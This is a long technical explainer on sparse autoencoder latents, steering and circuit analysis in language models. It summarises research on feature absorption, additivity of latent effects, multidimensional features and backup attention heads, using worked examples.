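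Another weakness of the design is that the first adjective does more than describe the shovel. It also separates the noun from "a" and moves it further from the start of the sentence. A latent for "noun straight after an article" should be inactive on "yellow shovel", so its loss would not be a failure. This might help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect, since the noun already follows an adjective when later ones are added. Comparing "a shovel" with "my shovel" would show how much of the loss comes from the preceding word alone. Bolik and colleagues also caution that adjectives are only one way to make a phrase more specific, and that the results might not extend to paraphrases.

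### Why TopK dictionaries cannot pass

A TopK SAE can pass the union test only in the trivial case where both words activate the same latents, because each token activates exactly k latents. If "yellow" and "shovel" share o latents, their union contains 2k − o, but "yellow shovel" can activate only k at its final token. If the words share no latents, at least half of the union must be missing at that token.

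The same limit affects the adjective test. With k = 40, if an adjective adds ten new latents at a one-token noun, ten others must drop out, so the lost-latent rate is 25%. This happens even if the network represents the two properties independently and the dictionary has a clean latent for each.

Because of this limit, which Bolik and colleagues note, losses in a TopK SAE are weak evidence about whether the network combines features. But the limit can't explain the losses in the Gemma and Mistral SAEs, which can activate more latents when an input requires them. The number of active latents can also vary in a BatchTopK SAE. In Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts*, which applies one to an image-generating model, some patches of an image activate more latents than others.

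### Latents that fire together

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of latents were active on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Two independent latents that are active on shares p(i) and p(j) of tokens would both be active on a share p(i)p(j). Many pairs were active together much less often than this, and some more often. Pairs that were active together more often than expected became less common as dictionaries grew. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary may replace such a pair with a single latent for the combination, as in the earlier example of the blue square.

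To find groups, they scored each pair of latents by the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. They then removed the links between lower-scoring pairs until no group had more than 200 latents. Some of the remaining groups were small enough to study by hand.

One group of latents in Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent is active in every case, and others respond to specific phrases such as "some of" and "all of". On "many of", the "some of" latent is stronger, and on "almost all of", the "all of" latent is stronger. A reader who knows what each latent responds to alone can predict what they do together. A similar group formed more separate categories in a sparser SAE for the same layer, which had an average of 22 active latents instead of 80.

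A group of weekday latents in GPT-2 small is harder to interpret. It has one latent for each day and an eighth that looks like a second "Tuesday" latent when examined alone. Clarke and colleagues found that the eighth latent is also active alongside the other days' latents when the token has no space before it, as in "Friday" at the start of a line. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs and features that occur together, Clarke adds that the day latent and the eighth latent then share the activation roughly equally. The latents don't exclude one another, but the label "Tuesday" is misleading because the eighth latent's role appears only in combination with the others.

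The groups can also have gaps. One Gemma group responds to the number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a probe for number words and found that a latent for "one" matched it more closely than the group's latents did, but was rarely active at the same time as them. They suggest absorption as a possible cause. They still found that most latents in the groups could be understood individually.

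### Features that need several dimensions

Apart from the ring of months, the features discussed so far have each had a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need at least two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates to split it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, so that

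$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

or they may never be active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, and dog breeds are their example of exclusive ones. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which makes this feature close to irreducible. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are dependent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. They also aren't exclusive, because both are nonzero almost everywhere on the circle, so neither a rule set nor a rule list describes such a feature well.

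Engels and colleagues found these circles by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. They tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else to its average, the models' answers shifted towards those for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activation at that token. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 questions correctly, so finding a shape in the activations doesn't show that the model can use it for a given task.

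To see how SAEs divide up such a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on an artificial circle. More latents slightly reduced the loss, with each one active on a shorter arc. We can see why from the activity needed to reconstruct a point exactly. Suppose n latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A point in line with a latent needs an activity of 1, but a point midway between two latents needs both of them, with a total activity of

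$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}$$

This is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. The penalty therefore favours many narrow latents, but the benefit soon becomes small.

The same pattern appears in real models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that individual latents respond to limited regions of such shapes and that only the whole group conveys the geometry. A "Monday" latent and a "Thursday" latent can each have an accurate label and never be active together. But neither label indicates that Monday is next to Tuesday, which is information the model needs to count days.

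Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Their definition is also purely statistical, so it doesn't by itself establish which units a network computes with.

### Opposite pairs

Some latents exclude one another because they represent opposite ends of the same line. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoders by that of the decoders. A latent's score was its highest product with any other latent, and a perfectly opposite pair would score 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of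 tokens scored above 0.9.

The pairs exist because a latent's activity cannot be negative. A single latent can represent only one half of a line, so an SAE needs two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If e is a direction and t is a threshold of zero or more, the pair computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e \cdot x - t), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-e \cdot x - t)$$

At most one feature in an exactly opposite pair can be above zero at a time. Real pairs are only nearly opposite, so both features might occasionally be active at once, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

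This exclusion differs from absorption because both latents can be described without exceptions, as "above average" and "below average". Someone reading only one description might not realise that the two latents measure the same quantity. For example, the combined activity of one pair in Gemma 2 2B closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents are by-products of SAE training. They removed the directions these latents covered from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned very few dense latents. When they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. The dense signals therefore come from the network, but the latents may not line up with the network's own features, since different pairs of directions can cover the same space. Sun and colleagues could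 explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

Some opposite pairs seem to change meaning from one text to another. In one text, a pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues used the pair to steer the model's writing and asked another language model which latent's examples the steered text resembled. That model found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. A label based on examples from many texts would miss what such a latent represents in any one of them.

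Other dense latents track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. If the Gemma 3 SAEs have similar latents, some could become inactive when an adjective moves "shovel" further along the sentence, and the union test would count them as lost. Such latents probably account for only a small part of the effect, because in Gemma 2 2B they are most common before layer 10, whereas the losses in the adjective test grew with depth.

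## Do the effects of features on the output add up?

An SAE's decoder guarantees that the effects of its latents add up in the reconstruction (see the first section). It doesn't guarantee that they add up in the model's output, because many nonlinear layers lie between the two.

A standard approximation shows what the gap between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects depends on. Let g be the output as a function of the activation h, and let a and b be the contributions of two latents. When the contributions are small,

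$$g(h+a+b) - g(h+a) - g(h+b) + g(h) \approx a^{\top} H\, b$$

The left side is the interaction between the two latents. H, the matrix of second derivatives of g, describes how the output curves. If everything after the SAE's layer were linear, H would be zero and all effects would add. Otherwise, two latents can interact even if their directions are perpendicular. Halving both contributions roughly halves each separate effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter.

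### A residual worked by hand

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure this gap with an additivity residual. They remove different subsets of a prompt's latents, record the output each time, and fit a formula that predicts the output by adding one number for each remaining latent. The residual is the share of the output's variance that this formula does not explain.

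With two latents, A and B, there are only four subsets.

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/3 |

In the second case, the average output is 0.75 and the variance is 3/16. Adding A raises the output by 1 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present, so the best additive formula gives A the average of these effects, 0.5, and B the same. It predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16, and the residual is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or 1/3.

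In the third case, the best formula predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and is again off by 0.25 each time. The residual is the same although the two cases are opposites, which researchers who study circuits call OR and AND relations. (The first section defined interaction by what ablation removes, which reverses the signs in the table.)

For larger sets of latents, Ma and colleagues prove that

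$$\text{residual} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{|B| \ge 2} \frac{\bar I_B^{\,2}}{4^{|B|}}$$

when every subset is equally likely. V is the variance of the output, B runs over all groups of two or more latents, and Ī is a group's interaction averaged over all the ways of keeping or removing the other latents. For a single pair this gives 1/16 divided by the variance, as above. Because the interactions are squared, the residual can't distinguish latents that substitute for each other from latents that need each other.

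A small residual also doesn't mean every latent has an effect of its own. Suppose the four outputs are 0, 10, 1 and 10. B adds 1 when A is absent and nothing when A is present, so its effect depends entirely on A. But the residual is only about 0.003, because A accounts for nearly all the variance.

### Removing latents that are already active

Ma and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose six behaviours: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun for the subject of a biography, recalling a fact, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and comparing two numbers. They usually measured the output as the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong answers. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

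For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token. They removed subsets of these latents and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384, fitted the formula to 256 and tested it on the other 128.

The median residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. This is unsurprising because the later layers are nonlinear and a squared error can't be negative. The size of the residual is more informative. In the main comparison, the medians ranged from 0.015 for indirect objects in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama, so adding up individual effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variance in a typical prompt.

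The main comparison used layers in the second half of each model, where relatively little computation remains. Effects were usually less additive in earlier layers. For fact recall in Mistral, the residual was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. For name copying in GPT-2 small, it was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.01 at layer 10. In Llama, however, the residual for name copying rose from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.26 at layer 27.

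The residual also depends on the number of latents. In Gemma 3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with 20.

These results could come from the network alone, whatever directions the SAE had learned. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced each prompt's 16 contributions with 16 randomly rotated mixtures of them, which had the same total and spanned the same part of activation space. The SAE's own latents had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral, the residuals were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures. The difference was sometimes tiny, as for comparing numbers in Mistral (0.065 and 0.066).

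So an SAE's latents are usually better units for predicting joint effects than arbitrary mixtures of them. But keeping a random half of the mixtures leaves, on average, two or three of the original 16 latents with negative activity, which a real SAE never produces. The later layers then receive unusual activations, which may account for some of the mixtures' extra interaction.

Ma and colleagues next added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the test subsets, rose in all 18 combinations, from an average of 0.978 with individual effects alone to 0.996 with pairs added. Pairs also did better than an equal number of randomly chosen triples, so the gain didn't come just from a more flexible formula. But the individual effects already ranked the subsets almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement.

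Near-additivity of this kind is compatible with absorption, because the test includes only latents that are active on the prompt. An absorbed "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", so it isn't among the 16 tested and can't interact with them. The effect of the "short" latent may then be nearly additive with those of the other active latents. A list-like dictionary could therefore have a low residual even if its labels needed exceptions.

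### Adding several directions at once

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, and the direction can come from an SAE. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) choose the latent in each layer whose activity correlates most strongly with correct answers, and add its decoder direction, scaled by the latent's average activity on correct answers. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with one latent per layer did better than steering with a single latent on five of eight tasks. But on a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 54% with a single latent and 40% with one per layer, though the 40% figure varied widely between runs.

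Ma and colleagues tested how well such effects add up. They took 16 of these directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations. They measured the output as the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects.

| Experiment | Measure | Individual effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing latents | Rank fidelity | 0.978 | 0.996 |
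| Steering | Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Steering | Residual | 0.642 | 0.389 |

Individual effects explained only about a third of the variance in steering. Accounting for pairs of features helped overall. It raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but lowered it in four of the 14 subjects, including from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of this variation is probably noise.

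One reason for the difference between removal and steering is the scale on which the researchers measured the output. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a simple rule that the logarithm of the odds that a model favours one concept over another changes in proportion to the steering strength. The derivation assumes that concepts are linear directions, so the rule may not hold where they are not.

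Even if the rule holds exactly, accuracy may not be additive. Suppose a question has two options, the log-odds of the right answer start at −3, and two steering directions each add 2. The log-odds are then −3 with neither direction, −1 with either one and +1 with both, so the effects on the log-odds add. But the model chooses the right answer only when the log-odds are above zero, so its accuracy is 0 with neither direction, 0 with either one and 1 with both. This is the third case in the earlier table, with a residual of 1/3. Averaging over many questions makes the steps in accuracy smaller but doesn't generally make the effects add.

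The individual directions may also have been weak. Cho and colleagues kept only the latents that improved MMLU-Pro accuracy in Llama, which left five of 31, so at least 11 of the 16 directions in the steering test would probably have failed this check. If most directions do little alone, interactions and noise make up a larger share of the variance.

The removal test also changed only one layer, whereas the steering directions were spread over 16 layers, so each direction after the first acted on activations that the earlier ones had altered. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that adding latents is inherently less additive than removing them. A fairer comparison would remove and add the same latents at the same layer and measure the same difference in logits.

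### Steering outside the usual range

There are still reasons to expect strong steering to be less additive. In eight of nine tests, Ma and colleagues found a lower residual when they removed only half of each latent's contribution, as the approximation at the start of this section predicts. Removing an active latent changes the activation by no more than that latent's existing contribution, but steering can change it by more.

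*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the steering strength in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At low strengths, the log-odds of the desired concept rose roughly linearly. At higher strengths, the curve bent and then levelled off, while the text became less coherent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to activations leaving the region that the later layers were trained to process. On the flat part of the curve, a second direction for the same concept would add little, even if it worked well alone.

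Later layers may also correct small changes. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that activations from real text lie in separate regions, or basins, and that later layers tend to pull altered activations back into them. In Llama 3 8B, refusing and complying with a request had different basins, and moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. Two directions might therefore interact if each is too weak to cross a boundary alone but they are strong enough together, though the paper didn't test combinations of SAE latents.

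Two steering vectors might also interact because they share a small component. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines the matrix of second derivatives for steering and finds a few sharp directions along which tiny changes cause large, erratic swings in behaviour. Removing the sharp part of a steering vector barely changed the vector's direction but typically reduced the curvature along it by a factor of four. By the approximation above, two vectors that share a sharp part could interact strongly even if they were almost perpendicular.

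*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, whose directions were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers subtracted any one of them at a moderate strength, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they subtracted all three at that strength, it sometimes produced the outline of a recipe filled with meaningless codes.

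Subtracting three directions moves the activation almost twice as far as subtracting one, so they also compared changes of about the same size.

| Directions | Outputs with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy latent alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

Five other sets of three latents produced no such codes in 360 outputs, but they caused more repetition and other obvious breakdowns than the original three. The type of damage therefore depended on which latents were involved. The evidence that the original three do something together that one can't do alone is limited, because the confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap slightly. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount at every token, even where a latent was inactive, so this was steering rather than ablation.

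Combining steering vectors causes similar problems when they don't come from an SAE. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, by comparing activations on texts with and without each one. They combined up to four vectors in four ways. With every method, the text expressed the traits significantly less strongly as they added more vectors. Stronger traits also came with less coherent text. Two of the methods averaged the vectors, which would weaken each one anyway. But the traits also weakened when they applied each vector at its own strength in a different layer, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

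### The same latent in different contexts

The additivity residual compares subsets of latents on one prompt, so it doesn't show whether a latent has the same effect on another prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They removed one latent at a time from the SAE's reconstruction of a layer in Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts where that latent was active, and recorded how the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary changed in each context.

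The result is one vector of changes per context. If v₁ to vₙ are these vectors, each scaled to length 1, the consistency of the latent's effect is their average cosine similarity:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

C is 1 if removing the latent always changes the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Hoang and colleagues expected value-like latents to behave differently from pointer-like latents. Value-like latents are tied to fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to. Pointer-like latents help with an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. The table shows how many latents of each kind had effects in a consistent direction.

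| Kind of latent | SAE type | Latents | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | all three types | 239 | 3 |
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |

The value-like counts include only latents with measurable effects in at least eight contexts. More of these latents (14% for ReLU, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka) had effects with some simpler structure, such as staying within a few directions. Many others fitted none of the categories, including about two thirds of the pointer-like latents. The results come from a single layer of one model, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

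A latent can be important even if its effect on the output varies between prompts. In a task where the model had to find a clue in the prompt and give the matching label, removing nine pointer-like latents from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine randomly chosen latents with similar activity left accuracy at 94% on average. A latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should raise different logits each time, even if it performs the same function.

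These findings don't contradict those of Ma and colleagues. A copying latent could add 1 to the score for "apple" in one prompt and 1 to the score for "car" in another, whatever other latents are active. Its effects would then add up exactly within each prompt but point in different directions across prompts. The two studies also measure different outputs. Ma and colleagues mostly track a single logit difference, which may change consistently even when the logits of other tokens do not.

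Changing the prompt can also change a latent's effect, because different latents are active and the later layers draw on different surrounding words. The additivity residual measures only interactions among the 16 chosen latents, with everything else held fixed. Even if it were zero, an effect measured in one prompt might not carry over to another.

A latent's effect can also change with its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Gemma 2 2B latent that was most active on text in which the model pointed out that it was an AI. As they subtracted more of its direction, the share of answers with such disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%. The text remained as varied as usual, but the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, which one would not have predicted from the latent's original label.

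### Putting interactions into the decoder

The experiments so far leave the decoder linear and look for interactions in the output. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead change the decoder so that latents can interact in the reconstruction. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms for pairs and triples:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

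Here z holds the latents' activities, and the model learns a vector a for each single latent, b with two subscripts for each pair, and c for each triple. Each pair's vector is multiplied by the activities of both latents, so it has no effect unless both are active.

The PolySAE paper uses Starbucks as an example. An ordinary SAE can add a "star" direction to a "coffee" direction, but the sum would be the same for a text that mentioned a star and some coffee, so it needs a separate "Starbucks" latent to represent the company. PolySAE can use the "star" and "coffee" latents and add a third vector when both are active on the same token. This could reduce the need for latents for combinations such as "blue square".

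With 16,384 latents, there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate vector for each. Koromilas and colleagues therefore build the pair and triple vectors from a small set of shared directions. This makes the SAE for GPT-2 small only about 3% larger.

They tested PolySAE on four language models against three types of SAE. Its reconstruction error was similar, but its individual latents were better at identifying labelled properties of texts, such as topic or language. The average score rose by about 8%, but the gain varied. Against TopK SAEs, it was 10.8 percentage points on GPT-2 small and only 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B.

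Koromilas and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the strength of a pair term in PolySAE and how often both latents were active, which suggests that the pair terms don't simply record which latents often appear together. They contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents, but a high correlation is expected there because covariance partly measures how often latents are active together. The low figure for PolySAE is more useful, though it doesn't show that the pair terms are meaningful. When a language model rated 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched the combined concept, only 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

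A steering test gave better results. For each of 27 combined concepts, the researchers added the directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations and checked how highly the model ranked a target word. For example, "Canada" and "oil" together should favour "Keystone", the name of a pipeline. PolySAE's directions did better than no steering for all 27 concepts, and better than an ordinary SAE's directions for 21. However, the researchers left out the pair term, so the test shows that training with pair terms improved the individual directions, but not that the pair terms can steer the model.

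In PolySAE, a latent's contribution depends on which other latents are active. The "coffee" latent, for example, adds one vector when it is active alone and a different one when "star" is also active. PolySAE's decoder therefore fails the condition of independent additivity from the first section, which every linear decoder meets. However, the dependence between latents is explicit in the decoder.

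PolySAE's pair terms and the interactions that Ma and colleagues measured also concern different parts of the network. A pair term describes how two features combine in an activation, which earlier layers compute. The additivity residual depends on what later layers do with that activation. "Star" and "coffee" could therefore need a pair term in the reconstruction even if their effects on the next word are additive, and they could also interact strongly in the output without needing one.

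## Do the parts of a circuit act independently?

The additivity residual shows that parts interact, but not whether either part alone is enough or both are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction by describing circuits using three kinds of gate. An AND gate produces its output only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate needs just one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own amount.

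A network can build each gate from a single ReLU. If x is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the outputs are as follows.

| Gate | Formula | No inputs | One input | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### Removing parts and restoring them

Researchers usually search for a circuit by removing parts of a working network one at a time. In the table, this is a move from "both inputs" to "one input". The output falls for AND and ADDER gates but not for OR gates, which need only one input.

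The reverse test starts from an altered prompt, such as one with a different name, on which the network no longer favours the original answer. Researchers then restore the activity that one part had on the original prompt. This takes a gate from no active inputs to one, so the test reveals OR and ADDER gates but misses AND gates.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy circuit that has six connections. A1 and A2 feed B1 through an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed B2 through an OR gate, and B1 and B2 feed the output C through an ADDER gate. C is 2 when everything is intact and 0 when everything is disabled.

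| Connection | C after removing it alone | C after restoring it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to B1, or A2 to B1 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 to B2, or A4 to B2 | 2 | 1 |
| B1 to C, or B2 to C | 1 | 1 |

A search for the smallest circuit that keeps C at 2 would stop at five connections, because it can drop A3 or A4 but not both. If the search makes each removal permanent, it drops whichever of the two it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Searches that test the connections in different orders can therefore return different circuits for the same behaviour. A method that tests each connection while all the others are intact identifies neither A3 nor A4 as essential.

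### The three gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-2 small. Their main task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They classified a connection as AND if only the removal test detected it, as OR if only the restoration test did, and as ADDER if both did.

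A check of these labels compared removing one connection leading to a part with removing two. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR connection changed little, but this is almost guaranteed because the OR label goes to connections that the removal test did not select.

How common each gate is depends on the search method. One method, which keeps every connection whose effect exceeds a threshold, found the three types in nearly equal numbers. Another, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, found far fewer OR connections. A third learns which connections to keep, and most of those were ADDER connections. The near tie between AND and OR may also come from the procedure, because Chen and colleagues matched the sizes of the removal and restoration circuits, and two sets of the same size each have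 equally many members that the other lacks. The proportions are therefore poor evidence about GPT-2 itself. However, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output across methods and tasks.

The types of gate also differ in what they connect. Chen and colleagues compared the IOI gates with an earlier study of what many of the model's attention heads do. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, a head that continues repeated patterns needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that track the previous word. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, usually in nearby layers, which suggests that these heads are interchangeable. ADDER gates spanned the longest distances, often combining early layers with late ones. This comparison covers only one task and one search method.

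### Parts that take over when others fail

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the indirect object identification (IOI) task to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues also found backup name movers, which normally do little copying but start copying the name when researchers knock out the regular ones.

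The circuit works like a rule list, with the regular heads supplying the name and the backups doing so only if the regular heads fail. The intact network shows a backup head's usual role but not what it can do, and someone who studied the head only in the damaged network would overestimate that role.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, partly making up for the loss. Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lowered the score of the model's favoured answer, and they lowered it less after the replacement. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of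 a network during training, can't explain this compensation because the model was trained without it.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these findings to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If the rocks arrive together, removing just one throw would not save the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to an OR gate. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, they call it preemption. Mueller treats backup heads as an example of preemption.

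In a network with preemption, the first part also cancels the effect of the second, the backup. A researcher can find the backup by removing the first part and searching again. With overdetermination, there is no obvious part to remove first, and testing every combination of parts is impractical. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller expected the effects of joint causes usually to add up, which would make each cause detectable. The OR connections of Chen and colleagues may be examples of such overdetermination, at least in a small model.

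Restoring parts doesn't solve the problem of preemption, because the test puts back only the activity a part had in the intact network, and a completely silent backup had none. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows another problem: the standard measure of one component's effect also includes its interactions with other components. In the IOI circuit, components whose importance depends on others could look irrelevant or more important than they were.

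### Finding backups by removing the first part

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the idea of removing the first part and searching again into a general method. They measure how much damage a component's removal causes in the intact network, and how much it causes once a chosen group of components is already gone. If A is that group and B is a possible backup, the growth in B's effect is

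$$\big[\Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A)\big] - \Delta(B) = I(A,B)$$

where Δ is the damage from a removal. This is the interaction defined in the first section, with the whole group A treated as one part. The score that Gong and colleagues use to rank components is slightly different, because it compares the size of the effects across all possible next tokens.

One paper proves that a perfectly silent backup can give exactly the same measurements in an intact network as a component that does nothing. On the IOI task, the paper's method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

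They also measured the size of the repair, using as their score the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name.

| Measurement | Intact network | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |

When Gong and colleagues removed three name movers, the heads that normally write the answer, the score fell by only 0.28. When they also held the backup heads at their usual outputs, so that these could not respond to the removal, the score fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backup heads together lowered the score by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

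As a group, the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact network, and their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. Under a strict rule list, a backup would do nothing until the name movers failed. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head, the method's ranking agreed with separately measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

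### A switch or a counterweight

A component can appear to repair damage without changing the rule it follows. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the score, and a later head always subtracts a quarter of whatever the name mover adds, so together they add 3. Removing the name mover takes away 4, but the later head then subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the score falls by only 3. The later head seems to have repaired a quarter of the damage, although its rule stayed the same.

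Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They say the most systematic earlier study, by Rushing and Nanda (2024), concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons gradually instead of removing it all at once.

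A strength λ of 1 means the neurons' normal activity, 0 means a value halfway between their activity on a true statement and on its false counterpart, and −1 means the activity for the opposite answer. If a later component were a switch, its contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that it was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

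Here E is component r's contribution to the correct answer. A component with a negative slope γ, which they call a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens. They fitted the lines at three signal strengths and predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. This share may be different elsewhere, because they chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The main results come from one task, but on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

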